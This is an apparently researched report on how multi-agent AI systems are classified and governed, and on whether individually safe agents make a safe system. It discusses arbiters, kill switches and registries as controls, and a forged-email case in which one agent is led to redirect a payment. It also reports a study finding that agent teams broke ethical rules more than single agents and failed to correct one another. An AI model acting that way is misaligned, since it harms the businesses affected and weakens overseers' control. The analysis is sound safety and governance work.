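NIST's proposed SP 800-53 control overlays for AI systems draw the clearest distinction between one agent and several. SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to a particular kind of system. Of the five proposed AI overlays, one covers single agents and another covers multi-agent systems. The separation is useful because an organisation that secures each agent may still neglect the messages between them.

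NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, which uses the project's former acronym, describes the two categories in almost the same words. Both involve autonomous decisions, limited human supervision and complex goals. The multi-agent description adds that the agents coordinate their actions, "working in concert" and operating "cooperatively". That fits versions A and B but fits version C poorly, because version C's agents cooperate enough to trade but don't share a goal. The seal supplier's agent is trying to sell at a high price, while the pump maker's agent is trying to buy at a low one.

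NIST has not published a draft of either agent overlay. It planned to release the first overlay for public comment in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, and then to proceed one use case at a time. As of late October 2026, the project had produced a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. The multi-agent overlay is currently a category with a short description, though it may eventually cover agents with different owners in more detail.

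NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), an initial public draft open for comment until April 2026, proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Among other questions, NIST asked readers how agents might be identified "in an enterprise architecture", which places the problem inside an organisation. It also asked how agent systems differ from microservices, the small programs that together make up many large websites.

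A broader effort, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, began in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three areas of work as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* includes interoperability among the aims, so NIST expects agents built by different companies to interact. A common protocol would let the pump maker's agent understand a supplier's agent, but it wouldn't let either company stop the other's agent.

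*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a finished US federal document from NIST, NSA and CISA, includes the coordinator in its definition of an agent system, which may contain several sub-agents "with software that orchestrates their interactions". Its voluntary advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends limiting communication between agents to intended channels, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, and building ways to terminate agents quickly. Each measure requires an operator with control over the system. Outside organisations appear in the advice as third parties that might report an incident or be harmed by one. The pump maker's suppliers would be in that position, even though their agents took part in the same transaction.

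International and industry bodies classify things other than architecture. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard for AI terminology, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. This definition covers a single agent, so an assessor can't use it to sort systems by how their agents relate. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security weaknesses, classifies risks in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). Two of the entries, insecure inter-agent communication and cascading failures, concern the links between agents. Both could apply to all three versions of the purchasing department, so an assessor could use the list to look for threats but not to decide which version a company has.

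### The consultancies' "agentic mesh"

The consultancies use "agentic mesh" for a system with a centre, although in networking a mesh is a network whose members connect directly to each other. McKinsey's *Seizing the agentic AI advantage* presents the "agentic AI mesh" as a way for one company to connect many agents, some custom-built and some bought from vendors. The company can add any agent, tool or model without rebuilding the system, and groups of agents can divide tasks among themselves. But the mesh also follows a principle of "governed autonomy", which means controlling agents through "policies, permissions, and escalation mechanisms". McKinsey wants the mesh to prevent "agent sprawl", the spread of duplicate agents that nobody supervises.

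McKinsey's *Rethinking enterprise architecture for the agentic era* explicitly calls the mesh "an orchestration layer". In its example, one agent manages inventory to save money while another manages it to satisfy customers. The mesh is supposed to resolve such conflicts by enforcing business rules and keeping a shared source of truth. It also provides "centralized visibility across distributed systems" so the company can audit its agents.

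McKinsey's text therefore covers the policy layer and the audit. The registry appears in a list of seven capabilities that accompanies the first report. The list includes a catalogue of agents and a registry of AI assets, according to a summary by VAST Data, a data infrastructure company.

Other firms recommend much the same components. Tata Consultancy Services' *Agentic architecture from autonomous intelligence to outcomes* defines an agentic mesh as a "governed fabric" in which agents find each other through a registry and a gateway and operate under policy controls. Bain's *How to architect for agentic AI* calls for centralized governance, unified agent registries, policy enforcement across the platform, and kill switches. Bain's *Governance, trust and the data foundation* adds monitoring and audit controls, on the grounds that when systems are separate, no single team can trace what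 an agent did from the first prompt to the final output.

*AI Agentic Mesh* (Talukdar, 2025), written by a product leader at Amazon Web Services in a personal capacity, describes the mesh as a stack of layers. Orchestrator agents sit near the top and coordinate the specialist agents below. Other layers assign each agent an identity and permissions, log every interaction, and allow overrides. Talukdar calls this "a control plane for autonomy". The term "mesh" comes from "service mesh", established software that manages traffic between microservices, which helps explain why engineers don't find it odd for a mesh to have central controls.

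A company with these tools can see its agents through the registry and logs, overrule them with policies and overrides, and halt them with a kill switch. That makes the company a global arbiter. Version A, including its orchestrator, could qualify as an agentic mesh, and so could version B if the pump maker added a registry and proper logs. Version C could not, because its registry is public and doesn't enforce rules on the agents it lists, and no company can read everyone's logs.

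The arbiter may be weaker in practice than in the design. A registry is useful only for agents that somebody has registered, and McKinsey worries about easy-to-use tools that let staff create agents without oversight. The company may also know little about how a vendor's agent works, although it can cut off that agent's access. Dilmegani, in *Agentic Mesh*, reports that real deployments still struggle with integration, isolation between agents and reliability. But in these cases the company has authority and fails to exercise it. The pump maker can shut down an unregistered agent it discovers on its own servers, whereas if it discovers an unexpected subcontractor's agent in version C, it can only stop dealing with that agent.

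The consultancies say less about systems outside the mesh. One of McKinsey's examples is a supply chain agent that moves stock between warehouses and negotiates "directly with external systems". If another company's agent runs the external system, part of the negotiation happens outside the mesh, and the records of what that agent did are outside it too. Talukdar predicts that "cross-enterprise meshes" will connect supply chains and healthcare networks over the next decade. These would be federations whose members share an agreement, so they would have more common authority than version C, where the companies have agreed only on individual orders.

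### Which schemes cover systems that nobody governs

These schemes reasonably leave out version C, because they are for people who build or run systems. A builder can choose between an orchestrator and a set of handoffs but can't choose who governs a supplier's agent. The omission becomes a problem when an assessor assumes that "decentralized", "task force" or "mesh" describes who has authority. A risk form should record the topology and the governance tier separately, because four agents joined by six links have the same topology whether one company owns all four or four companies own one each.

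| Scheme | What it classifies or describes | Where coordination comes from | Category for systems that nobody governs as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Message links and orchestration policies | An orchestrator, or a consensus rule in the experimenters' software | No |
| Anthropic | Ways to arrange model calls and agents | The developer's code, an orchestrator or a shared store | No |
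| OpenAI | Which agent controls the work | A manager, or each agent in turn | No |
| Reid and colleagues (2025) | Links, goals, communication, roles and memory | An orchestrator, or agents under one organisation's rules | No; open markets explicitly excluded |
| NIST control overlays | Security controls by type of system | Agents that work cooperatively | No; agent overlays not yet drafted |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Practices for handling incidents | Orchestrating software under an operator | No; outsiders appear as third parties |
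| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI terms | Not part of its definition of an agent | No |
| OWASP Top 10 | Security risks | Not a basis for its categories | No |
| McKinsey | One company's agent architecture | The mesh and the company's policies | No |
| TCS | One company's agent architecture | A registry, a gateway and policy controls | No |
| Talukdar | Layers of an agentic mesh | Orchestrator agents and a control plane | No; federated meshes predicted |

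## What "no global arbiter" means, and how many such systems exist

An agent system can be decentralized in at least four ways:

1. Direction: no agent or program assigns work to the others.
2. Ownership: the agents act for different principals.
3. Infrastructure: no single party runs the registries, message channels and payment services that the agents share.
4. Model supply: the agents run on models from different companies.

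A system can be decentralized in some of these ways and not others. Version B of the purchasing department is decentralized only in direction, because the pump maker still owns the agents and the servers. Version C is decentralized in direction and ownership, but somebody runs the public registry, and all the agents could use the same company's model.

Whether a system has a global arbiter depends mostly on who owns the agents. A global arbiter must be able to see, overrule and halt every agent, so if a pump maker has these powers over 19 agents and a stranger owns the twentieth, the system has no global arbiter. That system is still very different from one in which 20 strangers each own an agent. An assessor therefore needs to ask which powers are missing and over which agents. A company that runs the infrastructure or supplies the models may hold some of these powers.

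### Three tiers of common governance

The Gradient Institute's 2025 report covered only systems under one organisation, but the August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues sorts systems into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system by itself. It can trust its agents to the extent that it knows where each one came from. Versions A and B both have singular governance.

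Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents within a common framework. The framework consists of an agreement on matters such as liability and disputes, and shared infrastructure that can enforce some of the rules automatically, for instance by rejecting messages in the wrong format. The participants can write the rules themselves, or a mediator such as an online marketplace can set them. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both countries work within one international framework. Version C would move to this tier if the pump maker and its suppliers agreed on how their agents identify themselves and who pays for a mistaken order.

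In open environments, agents have no shared framework, and the safest policy is to treat every counterparty as possibly hostile. Version C is in this tier. An organisation can restrict its agent so tightly that a hostile counterparty can do little harm through it, as with a customer service agent that gives only standard answers. Or it can give the agent more freedom but have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, because it has several independent authorities and none is in charge.

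The words "any two" mean that an agent's environment depends on which agent it is dealing with. The pump maker's stock and sourcing agents are under singular governance when they deal with each other, but the sourcing agent is in an open environment when it messages an unknown seller.

Reid and colleagues chose governance over architecture to identify who can act on each risk. They argue that the available controls depend "entirely" on how much governance the agents share. The pump maker can make its own agents use a standard order form whatever their topology, but it can't impose the form on a stranger's agent, even one that takes instructions from the pump maker's orchestrator. Governance does determine who can impose a control, but "entirely" overstates its role, because an orchestrator also makes checks and logs easier to add.

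Reid and colleagues also say that an organisation enters a tier because of its deployment decisions, not because its agents become more capable. But sometimes another organisation makes the decision. If the pump maker's seal supplier adopted an agent, for example, that would change the pump maker's tier.

### Four hard cases

The four kinds of decentralization come apart most clearly in systems that are centralized in some ways and not in others.

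| Case | Who directs the work | Who owns the agents | Who runs the shared infrastructure | Who supplies the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers that debate and vote in one company's program | A voting rule | One company | The same company | One or more vendors |
| An orchestrator that hires strangers' agents | The orchestrator | Many principals | Registry operators and others | Various, often unknown |
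| A social network for agents | Nobody | Many principals | One operator | Various, often unknown |
| Many companies' agents on one supplier's model | Each company separately | Many principals | Varies | One supplier |

Suppose the pump maker runs five copies of its sourcing agent, which argue about the offers and then vote. The company has every power an arbiter would have, because it owns the whole program, as in version B. It may still fail to use those powers in time to stop a bad vote.

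A system whose orchestrator hires strangers' agents has a centralized layout but little central control. The pump maker's orchestrator might find three agents in a public registry and have one compare seals, one check customs rules and one book freight. A diagram would show the same star as version A, but the orchestrator sees only what the hired agents send back. It can reject their work but can't control how they do it. If the pump maker shuts the orchestrator down, the hired agents may carry on, along with any agents they have hired. The company can't halt them, and it has only weak powers to see and overrule what they do.

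Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that works much like Reddit. In February, *Is Moltbook the Next Privacy Issue?* (van Eeden, 2026) described it as new and exclusively for AI. The site's operator can read and delete posts, ban accounts and close the site, but the agents run elsewhere. If an agent reads a post and then deletes files on its owner's laptop, the operator can't see this, and banning the account won't stop the agent. The operator can therefore be an arbiter of the conversation but not of the agents, and an assessor could conclude that the system has a global arbiter or that it doesn't, depending on where the system's boundary lies. Reid and colleagues draw on Moltbook in their chapters on both federated and open systems.

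When ten companies' agents all use one supplier's model, the supplier may be able to shut them all down, even if nobody planned for it to have that power. If it hosts the model, it can refuse to process the agents' requests. It can also overrule them crudely, by retraining the model or blocking certain outputs. But it mostly lacks a view of the whole system. Anthropic's difficulty in linking separate tool calls suggests that a supplier could process every agent's requests without knowing which agents were dealing with each other, so it might not know when to shut them down.

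Suppliers have real leverage, but users can escape it, because no supplier can halt an agent that runs on its owner's copy of a model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* reports that Anthropic, citing engineering constraints, announced extra charges for Claude Code subscribers who connected it to OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. According to the software vendor MindStudio, OpenClaw has since broadened its support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

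Reid and colleagues treat a company and its model vendor as joint deployers of one agent, not as separate parties. That is sensible for a company assessing its own system, but it obscures that ten separately owned agents can all have the same vendor as a joint deployer.

### A design for a peer-to-peer network

Some researchers are trying to design networks with no central coordinator. Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks*, imagine personal agents on phones and laptops that pass subtasks directly to one another. BitTorrent, the file-sharing network, is a precedent, but it solves an easier problem because users can check a downloaded file against its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. No equivalent check exists for an agent's work, and an agent that advertises itself as a publisher may do the job badly or misuse the access it receives.

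The design has four parts, or "planes". The connectivity and identity plane gives each agent a cryptographic identity that stays the same when its network address changes. The discovery plane matches a plain-language request to agents that advertise the right ability. The execution plane handles the work, starting with a contract that sets the job's scope, budget and deadline. The trust and verification plane works across the other three.

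The advertisements expire quickly unless the agents renew them. A phone can be online but unable to take a job, perhaps because its battery is low or its owner has changed a permission, and a directory with old entries would keep sending it work.

The requester checks the other agent more thoroughly when the task is riskier. For a search of public information, the other agent's reputation is enough. Before handing over a private document to summarise, the requester sets a small test task, called a canary. For a booking, it requires signed records of the other agent's tool calls and, where possible, hardware-backed proof that the agent is running the expected software.

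Wang and colleagues tested part of the design in a simulator with between 20 and 200 agents, up to half of them fakes that exaggerated their abilities. The task was to find one agent to make a marketing poster and another to publish it. When the requester simply chose the top search result, the success rate fell quickly as the share of fakes grew. It fell much less when the requester tested the top poster-makers first and moved to the next if one failed. This result is modest, because the simulator replaced the difficult job of matching requests to abilities with a single advertised score. It also routed every search through a registry and didn't include the directory spread across members' own machines that the design permits.

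The registry's operator would have some of an arbiter's power, since it could see what agents advertised and remove listings, but nobody could halt the whole network. The checks protect one requester in one deal, so they wouldn't have prevented the ten manufacturers' agents from creating their shared freight calendar. Each of those agents was genuine and did what it had promised.

### Few companies connect their agents

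Few businesses appear to run real meshes. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare as of mid-2026, even within a single organisation. Coding tools were an exception because they start worker agents for subtasks. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation intentionally connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

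Agents that dealt with the public mostly did narrow, high-volume tasks, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering customers' questions from a handbook. Some of these systems passed queries from one agent to another, but often only one agent was active at a time.

The sample was small. The report's acknowledgements list ten people for these consultations, some from regulated industries that have good reasons to be cautious. Risk assessment may also keep the number of deployed systems down. Reid and colleagues say many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise.

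Negotiations between companies often have an agent on only one side. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but the suppliers' negotiators are currently human. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for firms including DHL, and the carriers' negotiators are also mostly human. Companies routinely use automated bidding in online advertising auctions, but an exchange sets the rules, and Reid and colleagues note that Google's and Meta's bidding systems don't yet use language-model agents.

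### Consumer agents spread faster

Consumers don't need a risk committee's approval to use an agent, so they could create meshes much sooner than companies. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger started as a weekend project in November 2025. By August 26, 2026, it had about 388,000 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, and 81,000 copies made by other developers, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

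OpenClaw runs on users' own devices, so its maintainers can publish an update but can't switch off everyone's copy. In February, the blogger Willison (2026) noted that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and planned to transfer the project to an independent foundation. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, by Osawa and Drew, describes volunteers struggling to keep up with the project's demands.

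Estimates of OpenClaw's use differ greatly, partly because some count installations and others count active instances or downloads. *Agents Unleashed*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions millions of installations within days of the project's surge in late January. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a mid-March count by the security company SecurityScorecard, which found 48,900 active instances in the United States and 85,000 in China. On September 1, *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the craze there had faded because the software was hard to use and expensive to run, and that the United States now had more instances. Worldwide, though, weekly downloads rose from about 835,000 during a low point in May to 4.7 million at a later peak, according to MindStudio.

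These are counts of software, not of meshes. Many of the uses described in *Agents Unleashed*, such as organising a schedule or posting to a personal website, need no other agent. An OpenClaw agent becomes part of a mesh only when it deals with somebody else's agent and no common authority covers both. In September, InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported changes to OpenClaw's collaboration features. These might make it easier for different owners' agents to deal with each other, or they might just help one owner's agents work together.

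Growth in personal agents could also make the field more centralized. Microsoft's Scout uses OpenClaw's technology but adds administrative controls for companies, which put the agents back under a single authority. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026, and it gained more than 500,000 users in a week, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), an automated summary of another outlet's story. Meta could presumably suspend the whole service, which nobody can do with OpenClaw.

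### Shared places, registries and payments

Moltbook has the largest documented population of interacting agents among these examples. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The site had over 1.5 million registered agents, though security researchers could link them to only about 17,000 people. Agents with many different owners can clearly interact in large numbers, but on Moltbook they do so through one operator's website.

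The AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, is much smaller. It gives agents from several AI companies their own computers, email and a group chat. Sage has banned an agent, so the village has an arbiter. But its agents also contact outside agents, which Sage cannot ban. Reid and colleagues report that the village's agents listed themselves in registries such as Mycelnet and created a public GitHub repository where outside agents can find them. These contacts come close to a real mesh, although they are part of a research project and people told the agents to make them.

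The infrastructure for larger meshes is immature. MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry that many institutions would run jointly, with reputation scores for the agents in it. Reid and colleagues found no working reputation system that both resists fake identities and corrects for agents' tendency to pass on more praise than criticism.

Payment services are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things. The merchant and both banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services at around the same time. A card issuer can refuse a payment even if it can't see or halt the agent, so an open environment that relies on card payments has some common authority over one important kind of action.

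The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents advertise their abilities on "Agent Cards" and delegate tasks to each other. Widespread use of A2A would be only weak evidence of meshes, because a company can also use it between its own agents.

### How urgent the problem is

If meshes stay rare, most organisations should concentrate on the agents they own, which can already fail in ways the organisation can address. Waiting would also let designers see which protocols and registries people use. Reid and colleagues present their discussion of agent-built environments as an exploration of what could happen, not a forecast.

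If consumer agents keep spreading, waiting to assess them and build safeguards could be risky. OpenClaw grew from a weekend project to more than 130,000 active instances in two countries in about four months, so an assessor who reviewed systems once a year could have missed the entire rise. Reid and colleagues argue that identity systems, monitoring of whole agent populations and emergency stops like the circuit breakers in financial markets are easier to build while open environments are still forming. Adding them later may be impossible. Email is a discouraging precedent, since its designers didn't include a reliable way to verify senders, and providers have spent decades fighting spam.

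The evidence is better on how rare meshes are now than on how quickly they will grow. Either way, an organisation should already be asking whether the suppliers and customers in its existing systems use agents, which takes little effort. Shared infrastructure is a harder decision because it would cost far more and no single company could build it. The case for building it now depends on growth in dealings between agents, which download figures and user counts don't measure.

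## Whether safe agents make a safe system

Many assessments take for granted that a system is safe if every agent in it is safe. The argument against this assumption has three steps:

1. Assessments mostly test agents one at a time.
2. Some harms arise only when agents interact.
3. So an assessor who has passed every agent has not yet cleared the system.

The first step describes current practice fairly well. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers developed most safety methods, from training on human feedback to monitoring a model's written reasoning, with a single powerful system in mind. Autonomy certificates would cover one agent each, and ARC sorts agents individually. There are exceptions, such as the separate multi-agent overlay NIST plans. The conclusion doesn't depend on this step, which only explains why the gap matters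 in practice. Even if every assessor tested whole groups, passing the agents one by one still wouldn't be enough.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden result alone, can reach it together when the result requires a combination of abilities. For example, stealing from a pump maker might require both changing a supplier's bank details and releasing a payment. If one agent can only change the details and another can only pay, each would pass a safety test on its own. But a forged email could lead the first agent to replace the supplier's bank details with a thief's, and the second would then pay the new account as usual.

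*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result differently. It defines a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a dangerous set. It constructs two families of agents that are all safe alone, but a pair with one agent from each family is unsafe only if the two match. Proofs like these need just one counterexample, so they rule out any guarantee that safe agents form a safe system but don't show how often safe agents form an unsafe one in practice.

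### Five agents and a majority vote

Suppose the pump maker has five agents check whether a supplier's safety certificate is genuine, and it follows the majority. Each agent is wrong in 20% of cases. The majority is wrong when at least three agents are. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8%, which is a large improvement on one agent. If all five always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time and four of the agents add nothing. If they copy one another in half of the cases and answer independently in the rest, the rate is halfway between the two, at about 12.9%.

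The majority can be wrong more often than when all five agents err together. Suppose exactly three agents are wrong in a third of cases, with the errors shared evenly among the five, and none are wrong in the rest. Each agent still has an error rate of 20%, but the majority is wrong a third of the time. At the other extreme, if exactly one agent is wrong in every case, the majority is always right.

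| How the errors fall | Each agent wrong | Correlation between two agents' errors | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one agent errs in every case | 20% | −0.25 | 0% |
| Independently | 20% | 0 | 5.8% |
| Together in half of cases, independently in the rest | 20% | 0.5 | 12.9% |
| Always together | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Always in threes | 20% | 0.375 | 33.3% |

An assessor who recorded only each agent's error rate would get the same five numbers for every row. This is the simplest form of the composition argument. It shows that the second step is too narrow, because these agents never exchange a message but can still fail as a group, depending on which errors coincide. A company that owns all five agents can easily check for this by giving them the same certificates and comparing their mistakes.

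### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have compared models' errors many times and found that they are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

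Later work on stronger models supports this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models acting as judges, which choose the better of two responses. To express how much independent evidence n judges provide, they use the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten small open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56. The three together were worth about 1.4 judges, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict.

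Correlations this high undermine the case for voting. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label whether one sentence followed from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. Kohli found that differences in item difficulty accounted for only a small part of the shortfall.

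A group of models that votes can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but without an answer key, nobody would have known which one.

When agents' errors are correlated, adding more voters reduces the majority's error rate only to a level above zero, as Li and Hai (2026) show in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Repeated runs of one model voted almost identically, and taking the majority of three reduced the average loss by only 0.001. Between open-weight models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6 on the scale that their formula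 uses. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time, that correlation implies that the majority's error rate can't fall below roughly 14%, however many agents vote.

Average correlation is an incomplete guide too, as the last row of the table suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model fails at once, which limits any method of choosing among their answers. On one mathematics benchmark, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of problems, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure comes from only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

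These results come mostly from test questions with known answers, and agents that use tools and look things up might have fewer errors in common. But the results are strong enough that an assessor should require evidence that agents' errors are independent.

Correlated judgments also matter when decisions aren't combined by vote. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the overlap is legitimate, because good recruiters would also agree about unsuitable candidates. Still, each firm could have audited its own model without learning how many applicants got no interview anywhere.

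### The same four agents in 24 orders

How interacting agents are arranged can change the group's decisions even if the agents stay the same. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, tested this with 5,760 synthetic credit applications, covering every combination of a fixed set of names, ages, visa statuses, incomes, credit scores and loan sizes. Four agents running on the same model, with the same instructions throughout, played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate.

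In the sequential arrangement, each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. The researchers ran all 24 possible orders on two models. Across those orders, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and from 71.5% to 93.2% with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. Hedged phrases such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" also raised denials by 23% compared with a neutral description of the same data.

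In the parallel arrangement, the four agents answered separately and a judge, also a language model, made the decision. This removed the effect of order, but the small model then approved 98.3% of applicants, including about 95% of those with low credit scores, so the process barely distinguished between good and bad risks. The larger model did better, approving 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high ones.

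The paper's full title adds that safety and fairness do not depend on model scale or alignment, which overstates the findings. Scale determined whether the parallel arrangement worked, and the researchers didn't vary alignment. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the main effect. Its main text gives a range of 67% to above 95% for the small model and a spread of 14 points for the larger one, while the appendix gives the figures above. A third model, Qwen 2.5 72B, was tested in only eight orders. All three are older open models, and they were tested on a single synthetic task.

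An approval rate isn't a direct measure of harm either, because the study wasn't designed to establish a correct lending rule. But the study does show that testing one arrangement of agents may reveal little about another. If the four agents passed a lender's test in one order, the lender could still get very different decisions after a programmer swapped two of them.

Both arrangements had a final decider, so the study can't show what happens without one. But with the larger model, the last agent in the chain hardly ever used its power to overrule the first. The agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors.

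### Groups with no coordinator

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes experiments with no central decision-maker, using populations of 24 agents that all ran on the same model. Software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent could see its own last five interactions, but its instructions didn't mention a wider population. Every population nevertheless settled on a single letter, in most cases within 15 rounds.

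The group's choice of letter was biased in a way that the ordinary test of a single agent missed. In a simpler version with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 70B agent with no history chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By its third interaction it chose M 56.3% of the time, and successful matches then reinforced the preference until the population converged.

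The researchers traced this bias to single agents' responses to particular histories, which complicates the claim that it exists only in groups. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. An assessor could find that asymmetry by giving one agent an invented history. But the assessor would need to know which histories to invent, and with real tasks instead of two letters, there would soon be too many possibilities to manage.

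The populations could also be vulnerable to outsiders. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the losing letter and measured how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. The low end would be worrying in an open environment, where anyone can add agents. But a preference for a letter is harmless, the models are older, and each population used only one model, so these percentages are not direct estimates for a market.

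Roles can also emerge without a coordinator, although the evidence is less striking than it first appears. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten agents guessed numbers that needed to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so they needed to behave differently.

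Riedl measured synergy, meaning information about the group's future that the agents provide jointly but not individually. The pooled results showed evidence of synergy under all three sets of prompts, although on one test only about 3.5% of individual groups showed it clearly. Stable, complementary roles appeared mainly when the prompts gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what the others might do. The agents divided up the roles themselves, but a person had written the instructions that made this likely. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of prompts. According to the summary of the results in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), performance improved only when agents had both a common aim and complementary roles. The results support the idea that groups have properties of their own, but they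 come from one harmless game and do not show that those properties are dangerous.

### Abilities that no member has

The most alarming version of the composition argument concerns capability. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the tasks humans do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. The network would be generally capable even though no single agent was. Developers who check each model against a capability threshold could therefore miss this.

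Multi-agent systems are ordinarily built to do tasks that none of their agents could do alone, and some already do this in a modest way. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial analysis together: one finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and an orchestrator writes the summary. Harmful tasks can probably be divided in the same way.

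Tomašev and colleagues present the larger claim as a hypothesis, and their framework concerns future large networks, not those of today. They say only that it is "not inconceivable" that such a patchwork could form without a central orchestrator. To detect one, they suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for clusters of agents that stay in close contact. Nobody has shown that a network of strangers' agents has acquired a dangerous ability that its members lacked and their owners hadn't intended.

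### Whether decentralization creates the problem

Almost none of these findings depend on decentralization. The proofs apply whether or not the agents have a coordinator. The lending agents had a final decider, and the financial analysts had an orchestrator. Reid and colleagues also warn that individually safe agents may not form a safe system, but that warning appears in their chapter on agents under a single organisation.

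The most direct test supports the same conclusion. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organised teams on 12 tasks, in a simulated consultancy and a software company. The teams were better at achieving business goals but followed their rules of ethical behaviour less well. Agents working on a narrow part of a task lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole task, and well-behaved agents failed to correct others. On this evidence, a company that put an orchestrator in charge would still have to test the assembled team, so the pump maker needs to do that for version A just as much as for version C.

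Decentralization makes the problem harder to fix. In version A, the pump maker can compare its agents' mistakes, try the agents in several orders and keep the arrangement that works best. In version C, it may not know which models its counterparties use, and it can't rearrange their agents. If a seller's agent, a freight agent and its own agent all accept the same faulty specification, the pump maker can't tell whether the three judgments are independent.

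Having many owners could help if they chose different models. Hossain and colleagues found little benefit from changing provider, because leading models' errors were about as correlated across providers (0.42) as within one (0.40). Combining strong models with weak ones made the errors more independent, but on one of the two test sets, the mixed panel was less accurate than the three strong models alone.

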